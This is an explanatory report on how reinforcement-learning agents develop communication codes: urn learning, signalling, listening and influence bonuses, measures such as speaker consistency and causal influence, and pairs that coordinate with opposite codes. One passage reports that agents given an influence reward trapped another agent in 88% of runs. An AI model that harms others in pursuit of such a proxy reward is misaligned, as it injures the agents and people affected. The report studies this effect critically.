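Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analysed a simple learning rule that can be described with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, and the colours of the balls in it stand for signals. The receiver has an urn for each signal, and the colours stand for acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each colour. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the corresponding signal. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and takes the corresponding act. Both return their balls to the urns they came from,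 and if the act matches the state, each adds another ball of the same colour.

Let V(i, j) be the number of balls that link state i with signal j. In state i, the sender chooses signal j with probability V(i, j) / Σₗ V(i, l), so it chooses signals in proportion to their past success. A mismatch adds no balls, so unlike in the Q-learning example, it cannot undo a correct reading.

Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that these learners always end up with a perfect code when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Hu and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average from round to round and converges, but it may converge to less than the maximum.

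Learning can leave two flaws in a code: synonyms, which are several signals for the same state, and bottlenecks, which are signals that each cover several states. Hu and colleagues proved that learning has a nonzero probability of ending in each code that uses every state and signal and never has both flaws in the same group of linked states and signals.

Learners can get stuck with just three states and three signals. Suppose the sender uses signals a and b for state 1, and signal c for both state 2 and state 3. The receiver is always right in state 1 and right half the time in the other two, so the pair earns 2/3. They could earn 1 if b came to stand for state 3. But if only the sender changes and uses b in state 3, the receiver still acts for state 1, and if only the receiver changes and acts for state 3 when it gets b, it is wrong because the sender still uses b only in state 1. Both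 would have to change together, so this is the joint exploration problem again, in a code that partly works. Hu and colleagues give an example of a code that earns 80% of the maximum, which is what a pair earns with five states and five signals when two states share one signal.

Full babbling links every signal with every state, so it has both flaws in one group, and the analysis classes it as unstable. This result agrees with the slopes above, but it depends on the states being equally likely. The theorems also describe what happens in unlimited time and do not give the probability of each outcome. The problem is easier if only one side has to explore. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) prove in *The Algorithmic Advantage* that a Q-learning sender escapes babbling when interests agree and the receiver always responds optimally.

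### Rewarding informative speech and attentive listening

Eccles and colleagues tried to get each agent to start using the channel without waiting for the other to do so. As in RIAL, they passed no gradients between agents, but they added a term to each agent's loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. The speaker's term encourages positive signalling, where its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. The listener's term encourages positive listening, where changing a message changes what the listener does.

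The information in a message m about the speaker's history x is H(m) − H(m | x), where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Messages carry the most information when they vary a lot overall but are predictable in any given situation. When Eccles and colleagues maximised this quantity directly, they got poor solutions, so they used

L_signal = −E[λ H(m) − (H(m | x) − H_target)²].

The first part, weighted by λ, pushes the sender to use all its symbols equally often overall. The second part keeps the unpredictability of its choice in each state near a target, usually half the maximum. With two symbols, that target means choosing one of them about 89% of the time in a given state. In the game where A comes up 70% of the time, such a sender would be well above the level of consistency at which the receiver starts to gain by listening.

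The listener's term is

L_listen = −Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|,

where π(a | x) is the probability that the listener takes action a given its full history, x′ is that history without the messages, and π̄ is a learned estimate of how the listener acts when the messages are left out. Take a receiver that acts for A 90% of the time after symbol 1 and 10% of the time after symbol 2. On average it acts for A half the time, so after either symbol the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. A receiver with the opposite reading also gets 0.8. The term therefore rewards attention without favouring a particular code, and Eccles and colleagues stress that most ways of satisfying either term earn little reward. They wanted the terms to get the channel into use, so that ordinary learning could then find a useful protocol.

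They tested the terms on two tasks, with 50 runs for each setting. In the first, each agent saw one handwritten digit, and the listener had to give the sum after receiving one of 20 possible messages. Agents that do not communicate can earn 0.1 on this task. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find the treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search. In the table, a run is successful if its final reward was above 0.2 for the digits or above 13 for Treasure Hunt, where 13 was the best result in 50 runs without communication.

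| Terms added | Digit sums: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The digit experiment also gives evidence of why the terms work. During training, Eccles and colleagues repeatedly calculated how much each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel, given its partner's current behaviour. Without the added terms, both agents' possible gains stayed low. With the listening term, the speaker's possible gain rose first and the listener's followed, while with the signalling term the listener's rose first. This is what one would expect if each agent had needed the other to start using the channel first.

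Even with the terms, agents in Treasure Hunt often settled on a code that was useful but far from the best. In the run with the median reward, the speaker reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the other three. It had merged three states into one, much as the urn learners can.

### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead paid agents for changing what others do. Agent k receives

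r = αe + βc,

where e is its reward from the game, c is its influence, and α and β are weights. For messages, influence is

c = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ].

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent j's actions after the message that k sent, and the second averages them over the messages that k might have sent instead. D_KL measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they are the same. In the earlier example, the receiver acts for A 90% of the time after one symbol and 10% after the other. If the sender uses both symbols equally often, it earns an influence reward of about 0.37 for sending either one.

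Jaques and colleagues tested this with five agents in two games where each agent had its own reward rather than a shared one. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and agents cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick them too fast. Standard learners reached a collective reward of 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest. Agents rewarded for influencing others through messages reached 166 and 951, and agents rewarded for influencing others through visible actions reached 190 and 1,073. These figures come from the best settings found in a search for each method.

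In one Cleanup run with no message channel, an influencer moved only to go after an apple and otherwise stood still. The other agents could therefore tell from its movements whether there were apples they could not see.

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent could influence others in harmful ways through its actions, but they argue that a message can influence a listener only by containing something useful, because the listener learns how to act only from its own game reward and is free to ignore messages. They report that agents which were influenced more also received more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This evidence is suggestive at best, since settings in which agents learned well for other reasons could have raised both influence and reward. They also note that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that misled others would lose influence. This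 may not hold when agents meet only once.

The influence reward has a weakness when joint exploration is hardest. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker earns no influence reward whatever it sends. If the listener does respond, a speaker that picks symbols at random earns as much as one that reports the state. When Eccles and colleagues gave their speakers an influence reward, none of the 50 digit runs succeeded, and they suggested that the reward for random symbols was a likely reason. They saw no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt either.

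### What later work found

Later evidence has been more favourable to the signalling and listening terms than to influence rewards, though it is mixed for both. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity with an influence-related reward in Cleanup and Harvest. It found no conclusive evidence that this changed the outcome, but it used a different learning algorithm and did not tune the settings. More recently, *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by using influence-based rewards to encourage groups of agents to explore.

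*Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) adapted the signalling term to continuous messages and found that it usually improved learning, although training remained unstable on a negotiation task. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) compared learning biases with training the speaker to compress its observation into a message that preserves its content. On the RedBlueDoors task, adding a channel changed the average reward by −0.03 with plain reinforcement learning, by 0.55 with the biases and by 0.81 with the compression method. On an image task, the gains were 0.02, 0.06 and 0.27, respectively. The speaker can learn to compress what it sees before the listener has learned to use its messages, which removes half of the joint exploration problem.

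*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* retested several of these methods on a task in which one simulated robot sees the goal and another has to drive there. Plain RIAL succeeded 99.8% of the time, while the terms from Eccles and colleagues and the compression method each succeeded 93.1% of the time. Silent teams never succeeded. Plain learning could already solve this task, so the extra terms had little to fix and may have interfered with learning. The paper did not test them on its harder task. On that task, its own learned sender did no better than silence, but most of those runs improved when the sender started with a receiver that already listened.

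### Do the bonuses change the game?

Garrido-Merchán argues that a run that ends with an unused channel has converged correctly to one of the equilibria of its game, so the remedy is a way to select a better one. A training bonus can do this, but the agent then no longer maximises only the reward that defined its task. One could object that the code it learns solves a different game, and that the experimenter has simply rewarded communication. On Garrido-Merchán's account, the reply is that the perfect codes were already equilibria of the original game, and the bonus only helps agents reach them.

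The reply holds if the bonus is small or helps only at the start, but a large bonus can create new optima. In the game where A comes up 70% of the time, suppose the sender cannot see the state and sends random symbols. The receiver should ignore them and earn 0.7. If it acts for A after one symbol and for B after the other, it earns only 0.5, but the listening term adds the full weight of the bonus to its reward. With any weight above 0.2, the receiver does better by acting on the random symbols. The signalling term has a similar but milder effect, since its target favours an 89% code over a perfect one.

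The distortion seems to have been slight in the digit task, where successful runs with the signalling term alone averaged 0.99 out of a possible 1. Scoring agents on the original reward is a reasonable check, and by that measure the terms mostly had the effect described in the reply.

Influence rewards are harder to defend this way. In the best setting for Cleanup, α was zero for the part of the network that chose messages, so that part received no reward from the game. Jaques and colleagues also built a small test in which one agent could eat from an endless supply of apples or open a box that trapped another agent. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. Opening the box earned the agent no apples, so the influence reward had given it a new reason to open the box.

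When agents need a signalling or listening bonus to develop a code, the code is still evidence that communicating helps in that task, but not that the agents would have discovered this on their own. In the digit task, none of the 50 pairs without a bonus discovered it.

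## How can one tell that agents are communicating?

Researchers usually infer that agents are communicating when those trained with a communication channel get higher rewards than those trained without one. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) surveyed work on agents trained with deep reinforcement learning and found that every paper relied on either this comparison or the rate of task success.

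In a referential game, comparing rewards with and without a channel is an adequate test of communication, because the agents only send and interpret signals. When agents also act in a shared world, a higher reward with the channel still indicates that they use it, but doesn't show how. Reward is a poor way to compare two learning methods, since agents trained by one method may get more reward simply because they act better. Equal rewards with and without a channel don't prove that the channel is unused, because agents may use messages to solve a problem they would otherwise solve by habit.

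Lowe and colleagues therefore measure positive signalling and positive listening, the two behaviours that the bonuses of Eccles and colleagues reward, separately. By their formal definition, an agent shows positive listening if some message m from another agent makes

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0,

where π(o, m) is the listener's policy given its observation o and the message, 0 is an empty message, and the bars measure how far apart the resulting behaviour is. This condition is loose, as is the one for signalling, and most agents with a channel satisfy both to some degree, so the practical problem is to measure how much.

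### Measuring the speaker

Speaker consistency measures how well an agent's message predicts its own next action. Jaques and colleagues used a version scaled to run from 0 to 1. Lowe and colleagues use the plain mutual information,

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ],

where p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends m and then takes action a. Suppose that in 100 rounds an agent sends symbol 1 and takes action A 40 times, sends 1 and takes B 10 times, sends 2 and takes A 10 times, and sends 2 and takes B 40 times. If messages and actions were unrelated, each combination would come up 25 times. The result is 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.19. A perfect match between two equally common symbols and actions would give ln 2, or 0.69, and unrelated ones would give 0.

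A low score does not rule out signalling, because agents may send messages about something other than their next action. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* compared its learned code with several possible meanings in the task where one robot sees the goal and another drives to it. The code was a mixture of two of them, the goal's sector and the direction in which the driver had to steer. Knowing the symbol made guesses about the sector 17.6 percentage points more accurate than always naming the most common sector, and the gain for steering direction was 16.7 points.

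### Measuring the listener

The causal influence of communication (CIC) measures how much the listener's action depends on the message when everything else stays fixed. For each test game, the experimenter puts every possible message into the listener's input in turn and records the probabilities of its actions. In the one-step version,

CIC = average over games of Σₐ Σₘ π_S(m) π_L(a | m) log [ π_L(a | m) / p(a) ].

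Here π_S(m) is the probability that the speaker sends m in that game, π_L(a | m) is the probability that the listener then takes action a, and p(a) is the average of π_L(a | m) over the messages.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of game. In the first, the listener takes action A 90% of the time after symbol 1 and 10% after symbol 2. In the second, the payoffs make the opposite response better, so the percentages are reversed. If both symbols have equal weight in every game, each kind of game gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, so the overall CIC is 0.37.

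Counting which actions follow which symbols would miss this. Over all the games, the listener takes A half the time after either symbol, so the counts show no relationship. Instantaneous coordination, a measure that Jaques and colleagues introduced, relies on counts of this kind. Counts can also show a relationship when the listener ignores every message, if both agents see the payoffs and respond to them. Changing the message while holding the payoffs fixed removes this common cause.

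*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) offers a vocabulary for such cases. It divides the information that several sources carry about a target into unique information, which only one source has, redundant information, which they share, and synergistic information, which is available only from the sources together. In the example above, the symbol and the kind of game carry synergistic information about the listener's action, because neither predicts it alone but together they predict it well.

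CIC can also miss communication. A speaker with a perfect fixed code sends only one symbol in a given situation, so π_S puts all its weight on that symbol and the formula gives zero, even if the listener follows every symbol exactly. Weighting all messages equally avoids this. The one-step version also misses delayed effects. Peters and colleagues describe a longer version, which compares how unpredictable the listener's actions are given its history with and without the messages. Averages over time can be misleading too. Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence exceeded its own mean in less than 10% of time steps.

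### Messages that predicted actions and changed almost nothing

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on matrix games, in which two agents act at the same time and each has a table of its rewards for every combination of actions. The two tables differed, so the agents' interests overlapped only partly. Both agents saw both tables, so a speaker could tell the listener what it intended to do, but nothing new about the game. Before they acted, one agent, chosen at random, sent a symbol and the other sent one back. The agents learned by REINFORCE.

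When the payoff tables stayed the same throughout training, the agents did not learn to communicate. They settled on single actions, or cycled through actions when their interests were directly opposed. Lowe and colleagues then made each agent harder to predict by drawing new tables at random in every round, and the agents seemed to communicate. With two actions each, speaker consistency was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random messages, and a plot of one pair's behaviour showed an agent clearly signalling its next action.

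The agents were then retrained with parts of the system changed. The table shows speaker consistency for three game sizes, and average reward for the smallest.

| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions | Reward, two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Random symbols replace all messages before they arrive | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Message layer receives no training | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
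| Separate networks produce messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

When messages were scrambled, an agent's messages could not affect its partner, but they still predicted its own actions as well as before. Rewards were about the same in every condition.

The listeners' behaviour agreed with this. By the formula above, a message with no effect scores 0, but the CIC values that Lowe and colleagues report for the smallest game start at 1.386, the natural logarithm of the number of available symbols (four). The effect of messages is therefore measured by how far CIC rises above that minimum. In the smallest game, CIC averaged 1.408 and was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of games. With four and eight actions, the shares were 97.9% and 99.9%.

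To investigate why agents would ignore information about their partners, Lowe and colleagues trained small networks to predict the partner's action from the listener's inputs. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce the networks' accuracy, because the payoff tables already provided most of the information the message could.

The pattern also appeared with a different learning algorithm and agents that remembered the previous five rounds. With two actions, speaker consistency was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

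These games gave the agents little need to communicate, so the experiment is not evidence about how often messages go unused elsewhere, and Lowe and colleagues don't claim that it is. They do suspect that the same false signal could appear wherever messages and actions come from shared layers, which is a common design.

### Why shared layers produce this result

A network of this kind processes its input through shared layers, and two separate output layers then choose the action and the message. The output layers are linear, so they only take weighted sums of the values in the last shared layer. To choose actions well, the network has to learn shared values that differ clearly between situations that call for different actions. The message layer uses the same values, so its messages tend to differ between those situations too, even if its weights are random.

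For example, suppose one shared value is 2 when the agent is about to take action A and −2 when it is about to take B. An untrained message layer happens to multiply this value by 0.5 to get the log-odds of sending symbol 1 rather than symbol 2. The agent then sends symbol 1 with probability logistic(1) = 0.73 before A and 0.27 before B. If the two actions are equally common, speaker consistency is 0.11, even though the agent has not been trained to send messages.

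Lowe and colleagues plotted the values in the last layer and found this separation by action in the shared network, but not in the separate message network. Separate networks removed most of the correlation, but 0.124 remained in the game with four actions.

Jaques and colleagues also used one network with two sets of outputs, and they cited higher speaker consistency as evidence that influence rewards made communication more meaningful. Their comparison agents had the same structure and scored lower, so shared layers alone cannot explain the difference. But speaker consistency alone does not show whether other agents responded to the messages.

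### Why silencing a trained channel misleads

One test is to train agents with a channel, then switch it off and see whether their reward falls. Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on this test, because neural networks can fail on any input unlike their training data, even if the missing messages held no useful information.

Suppose a receiver can see the state for itself, with s = 1 for state A and s = −1 for state B. It acts for A whenever

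4s − 5 + 5(m₁ + m₂) > 0,

where m₁ and m₂ are 1 for the symbol it receives and 0 for the other. Every real message adds 5 and cancels the −5, so the receiver always acts correctly and it makes no difference which symbol arrives. If the experimenter silences the channel by setting both inputs to 0, the receiver acts for B every time. With equally likely states, its reward falls from 1 to 0.5, though the messages never told it anything. By the formal definition of positive listening this receiver counts as a listener, because that definition also compares a message with an empty one. Comparing two real messages avoids the mistake.

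The effect of removing agents' messages can be hard to interpret. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), agents optimised their policies with messages and then acted without them. Reward fell from 2,527 to 982 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose joints are split among several agents, but did not fall on one of two tasks with another robot. The loss on HalfCheetah could mean that the messages were informative, or that the policies had come to depend on receiving some input. The paper acknowledges that testing whether a task needs messages would require a model trained without them.

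### What newer measures add

Several measures from 2026 deal with this problem by replacing a message with a real one from another case. They come from work on language models that exchange internal numerical representations instead of text, but the logic applies to any channel. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, compare a receiver's accuracy when it gets the message for the current problem, a message for another problem, and no message. The overall effect of the channel then splits into two parts:

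(current − none) = (other − none) + (current − other).

The effect of messages on accuracy is the sum of two parts, the effect of receiving a message about the wrong problem and the value of the right content. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy fell by only 1.00 percentage point when it received messages, because a loss of 6.17 points from messages about other problems was mostly offset by a gain of 5.17 from the right content. On harder problems, messages raised accuracy by 15 points. A test that only compared accuracy with and without messages would have attributed all 15 points to communication, although 8.33 of them remained when the message concerned the wrong problem.

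*Draft-KV* (2026) and *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) make similar swaps. Zhang and Emu also compare the sender's message with one that the receiver generates for itself using the same amount of computation. A message may help only because it lets the receiver process the problem further, in which case a second agent contributes nothing. They also found that large changes in a receiver's predictions did not necessarily improve its answers, so a message's influence and its usefulness need separate measurements.

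*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) estimates how well the behaviour of three agents together predicts the group's future, and whether their joint information concerns the goal. This method can detect coordination that is not visible in any pair of agents. But agents can also become coordinated by responding to the same feedback, so the method cannot replace interventions on messages.

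Other recent work uses the older terms more loosely. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening as the gain in reward when communication is enabled. It uses "speaker consistency" to mean the similarity between messages about the same type of event, so a sender that always sent the same message would get a perfect score. Peters and colleagues find that researchers use measures of signalling and listening less often than measures of a code's structure.

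### A practical set of tests

As an illustration, the table compares a pair of agents that has a perfect code with a pair that babbles, in the game where state A comes up 70% of the time and only the sender sees the state.

| Test | Perfect code | Unused channel |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with the trained channel | 1 | 0.7 |
| Scrambling: reward with messages from other rounds | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| Intervening: CIC with equal weight on both symbols | 0.69 | 0 |
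| No-channel baseline: reward of agents trained without messages | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Scripted sender: reward of a receiver that has learned a hand-written code | 1 | 1 |

Scrambling the symbols keeps them familiar to the receiver but breaks their link to the current state. Here it lowers the reward by 0.42, even though agents trained without the channel would earn 0.7, only 0.3 less than with it. The scrambled pair does worse than those agents because its receiver still acts on the symbols. Scrambling after training therefore tests whether the content matters, while comparison with agents trained without the channel measures how much the channel adds to the reward. Lowe and colleagues instead scrambled the symbols throughout training, to find out how much signalling appears when no agent can benefit from it.

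Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, reports a positive result from intervening in a task designed for that purpose, and limits the claim to that task. Such a result shows that the message affects the action, but not that the agents interpret the message the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), agents earn reward with codes they read differently.

The no-channel baseline needs to be competent. In the driving task from *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, silent teams learned to stand still and never succeeded, while a scripted driver that guessed a sector and went there succeeded 24.2% of the time without messages. The learned channel raised the success rate by 74.0 percentage points over the scripted driver, compared with 98.3 points over the silent teams.

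A scripted sender helps to explain a negative result. In the paper's harder task, two robot arms carried a bar to a target that only one of them could see. Teams with a learned sender succeeded 56.2% of the time and silent teams 49.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Teams with a scripted sender limited to the same two bits per decision succeeded 93.6% of the time. Communication could therefore help in this task, and two bits per decision were enough, but the agents had failed to find useful messages.

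## Does successful coordination show that the agents understand each other?

Swapping or scrambling messages can show that their content affects what the receiver does and how much reward it earns. Two agents can pass every such test and still use the same symbol for opposite things. They can also agree closely on how to use symbols that refer to nothing a person would recognise. Experimenters have found both patterns in agents with perfect or nearly perfect scores.

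### Full reward from opposite codes

*Successful Misunderstandings* tests whether coordination implies shared interpretation. Two agents play a game with two states, red and green, and two actions, opening or closing a switch. In each state, one action is right and gives both agents a reward of 1, while the other gives both −1. Each agent is sometimes the sender and sometimes the receiver. The sender sees the state but not the action, the receiver sees the signal but not the state, and neither knows in advance which action suits which state. The set-up represents agents that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines.

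Each agent tracks the total reward it has earned with each signal-state pair and uses these totals when it sends signals. It keeps separate totals for signal-action pairs and uses those when it receives signals. An agent can invent new signals, and it forgets any it has not used in its last 20 episodes.

Across 1,000 runs of 10,000 episodes each, the average reward reached 1.00 and vocabularies shrank to about two signals. Yet if the sender had received its own signal, it would have chosen the same action as the receiver in only 49% of episodes. In about 40% of runs the two choices nearly always agreed, and in another 40% they almost never did.

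The table shows one pair with opposite codes, X and Y, in a game where the correct action is to open for red and close for green.

| Episode | Signal | Receiver's action | Reward | What the sender would do on receiving that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X sees red | 1 | Y opens | 1 | Close |
| X sees green | 2 | Y closes | 1 | Open |
| Y sees red | 2 | X opens | 1 | Close |
| Y sees green | 1 | X closes | 1 | Open |

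These are the only four possible episodes, and all earn full reward. X sends 1 for red but acts for green when it receives 1. Each agent stores what it learns as a sender separately from what it learns as a receiver, so the code from X to Y and the code from Y to X are learned separately. Each direction has two equally good codes, so if chance decides between them, the two directions will match half the time. With three states and three signals, there are six perfect codes in each direction, and the chance of a match falls to one in six. *Successful Misunderstandings* repeated the experiments with a game of that size, and with unequal rewards, and reached the same conclusions.

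X and Y can be said to understand each other as long as they only play this game together, since each reads the other's signals correctly. But X can reach a false conclusion if it assumes that Y reads signals as X does and uses this to work out which action is right. When X sees red, it sends 1 and earns a reward of 1. X would have closed the switch on receiving 1, so it wrongly concludes that closing is right for red, and every further episode seems to confirm this.

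### Adding a third agent

The experimenters then added an untrained third agent and let any two of the three play for another 10,000 episodes. The average reward fell to 0.62 after 100 episodes and recovered only to 0.80, which means the agents chose the right action 90% of the time. Rewards recovered fully in runs where the original pair shared a code, but ended lower and varied widely in runs where the pair had opposite codes. In the table, X sends 1 for red and Y sends 1 for green, so a newcomer that receives 1 cannot tell what it means without knowing who sent it.

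The learning rule probably contributes to this failure. By the time the third agent arrives, the original two have stopped exploring at random, and each of their habits has accumulated roughly 2,000 points of reward. A few hundred failures with a newcomer hardly change that. A learner that gave more weight to recent results might repair its code.

Under the same rule, a group of three agents that had all played with each other from the start did recover. They learned more slowly than pairs at first, averaging 0.36 after 100 episodes against 0.60, but they finished at 0.99 and interpreted signals alike 98% of the time. When a fourth agent joined, the average dropped to 0.82 and then returned to 0.99. A newcomer can evidently learn an established code if the existing agents all share it.

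Three agents do not reliably align if two of them never meet. When two were kept apart, average reward also reached 0.99, but average alignment was only 68%, and when the two strangers then played each other, average reward fell to about 0.7 and stayed there. Simple arithmetic accounts for the 0.7. Suppose X and Y have both played only with Z. Both must send what Z can read and read what Z sends, so X and Y send and read in the same way. All three can communicate if Z sends and reads with the same code, but if Z's two codes are opposite, X and Y misread each other every time. One pairing in three then earns −1 and the other two earn 1, which averages 0.33. If each case occurs in half the runs, the overall average is 0.67. A version with four agents in two groups ended at 0.68, and the same calculation gives 0.67.

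### Why three agents who all meet must share a code

*Successful Misunderstandings* bases the three-agent condition on experiments and does not prove it. The derivation below is this report's own and assumes perfect coordination, as many signals as states, and receivers that cannot tell who is sending.

Let sᵢ(x) be the signal that agent i sends in state x, and let rᵢ(m) be the state for which agent i acts when it receives m.

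1. If agent j always responds correctly to agent i, then rⱼ(sᵢ(x)) = x for every state x.
2. Agent i must therefore use a different signal for each state, since j would be wrong in one of any two states that had the same signal. With as many signals as states, i uses all of them, so rⱼ is the exact inverse of sᵢ.
3. With two agents, this gives r₂ = s₁⁻¹ and r₁ = s₂⁻¹. Nothing connects s₁ with s₂, so the two agents may send with different codes.
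4. With three agents who all meet, agent 3 has to read both of the others, so r₃ = s₁⁻¹ and r₃ = s₂⁻¹. It follows that s₁ = s₂. Agent 1 has to read agents 2 and 3, so s₂ = s₃.
5. All three agents send with the same code and read with its inverse. Each of them would also understand its own signals.

By this reasoning, two senders must use the same code if they share a receiver. A whole group can therefore be forced to share a code without every pair meeting, although *Successful Misunderstandings* treats contact between every pair as a necessary condition. In a ring of five agents, where each plays only with its two neighbours, agents two places apart share a receiver. Moving round the ring in steps of two reaches all five, so they must all use the same code. In a ring of four, steps of two reach only half of the agents, so the two halves may use opposite codes.

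The argument fails if there are more signals than states. With two states and four signals, agent 1 could use signals 1 and 2, agent 2 could use 3 and 4, and agent 3 could learn to read all four. It also fails if receivers recognise senders, because a receiver could then learn a separate code for each one. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, prove a related result for richer channels. If three agents all coordinate almost perfectly, the languages of any two of them must have some minimum similarity. But the proof assumes that coordination gets worse the more a partner's language differs from one the agent already understands, which excludes a receiver that has learned several very different languages equally well.

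### Do neural networks follow the same pattern?

Networks trained in pairs often fail to understand their own messages. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) gave each of two agents half of an image and had both choose the right caption from ten. The trained pairs did well together, but when an agent played with a copy of itself, success fell to 10%, which is chance level. Agents from groups of three to ten did as well with copies of themselves as with different partners.

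Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found the same difference in a foraging game, where two agents on a small grid must jointly pick up the more valuable of two items and each can see the value of only one. Pairs succeeded in 98.7% of games with each other but in only 6.5% of games with their own copies. For groups of three, the figures were 97.7% and 94.4%. Two agents were enough when training also included games with their own copies. Those pairs succeeded in 96.8% of games with either kind of partner.

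They then placed 15 agents in a ring and trained neighbours together, without games against copies of themselves. Some agents ended up sending messages more like those of a non-neighbour than those of their own partners. The derivation explains part of this, since agents two places apart share a receiver. But it also implies that all 15 agents would share one code, which did not happen. A likely reason is that the agents had far more possible messages than they needed, since they could send one of four symbols at each of up to ten steps.

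Giving both agents practice in every role does not solve the problem. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) report in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* on a fruit-and-tools task where either agent may hold the fruit. Pairs with a communication channel chose the better tool in 97.4% of games, compared with 88.5% for pairs without one. In 78% of games, each agent sent at least one message that clearly changed the other's behaviour, so there was positive listening in both directions. Yet an agent paired with a copy of itself was right only 67% of the time, which is worse than having no channel.

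Larger populations may also fail to produce a common language when some agents only send and others only receive. In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) found that receivers adapt to the particular senders they meet. Limiting this adaptation made the populations less multilingual.

### Agreement about noise

Agents that agree on how to use their symbols may still be referring to something quite different from what the designer intended. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, ran their noise test on agents from both versions of the game of Lazaridou and colleagues. The sender and receiver saw the same photographs in one version and different photographs of the same kinds of object in the other. The table gives the agents' success rates; guessing would score 50%.

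| Training | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents trained on different photographs did slightly better on noise than on the task they had trained for. The noise contained no objects, so it is very unlikely that the agents were naming objects.

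Bouchacourt and Baroni also found that the agents had come to represent images in almost the same way as each other, but that both had moved away from what the images show. For each agent, they calculated how similar its internal representations were for every pair of test photographs. In the same-photograph game, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98, but either agent's similarities had a correlation of only 0.33 with those of the original image features. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original features and −0.27 in the sender's representations. For a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

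When the experimenters swapped which of two noise images was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of pairs. This suggests that a symbol expressed a comparison between the two images rather than describing either one by itself.

### Why a perfect score allows arbitrary codes

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, trace the problem to the game itself. They call a code semantically consistent if inputs that share a message are more alike, on average, than inputs in general. Formally,

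average over messages m of Var(x | m) < Var(x),

where x is an input and Var measures how widely inputs are spread.

They compare discrimination, the usual referential game, with reconstruction, in which the receiver sees no candidates and must produce something as close to the target as possible from the message alone. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, all equally likely, with a variance of 16.25, and the sender has two messages. In the discrimination game, the receiver sees the target and one other candidate, drawn independently.

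| Inputs that share a message | Average variance within a message | Success in discrimination | Squared error in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, and 9 with 10 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 1 with 10, and 2 with 9 | 16.25 | 75% | 16.25 |

In discrimination, the target and the other candidate have different messages half the time, and the receiver is then certain of the target. Otherwise it guesses. Both codes therefore score 75%, the best possible with two messages, although the second is not semantically consistent. In reconstruction, the second code is useless because the receiver's best guess after either message is 5.5, the average of all four numbers.

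Ben Zion and colleagues prove this in general for receivers that can learn any rule. In a discrimination game where the receiver chooses between the target and one other candidate, the best sender minimises the sum of P(m)² over messages, where P(m) is how often it sends message m. This sum does not depend on which inputs share a message, so any code that uses all messages equally often is optimal. In reconstruction, the best sender minimises the average variance among inputs that share a message. Every optimal code for reconstruction is therefore semantically consistent, provided the sender can produce at least one such code.

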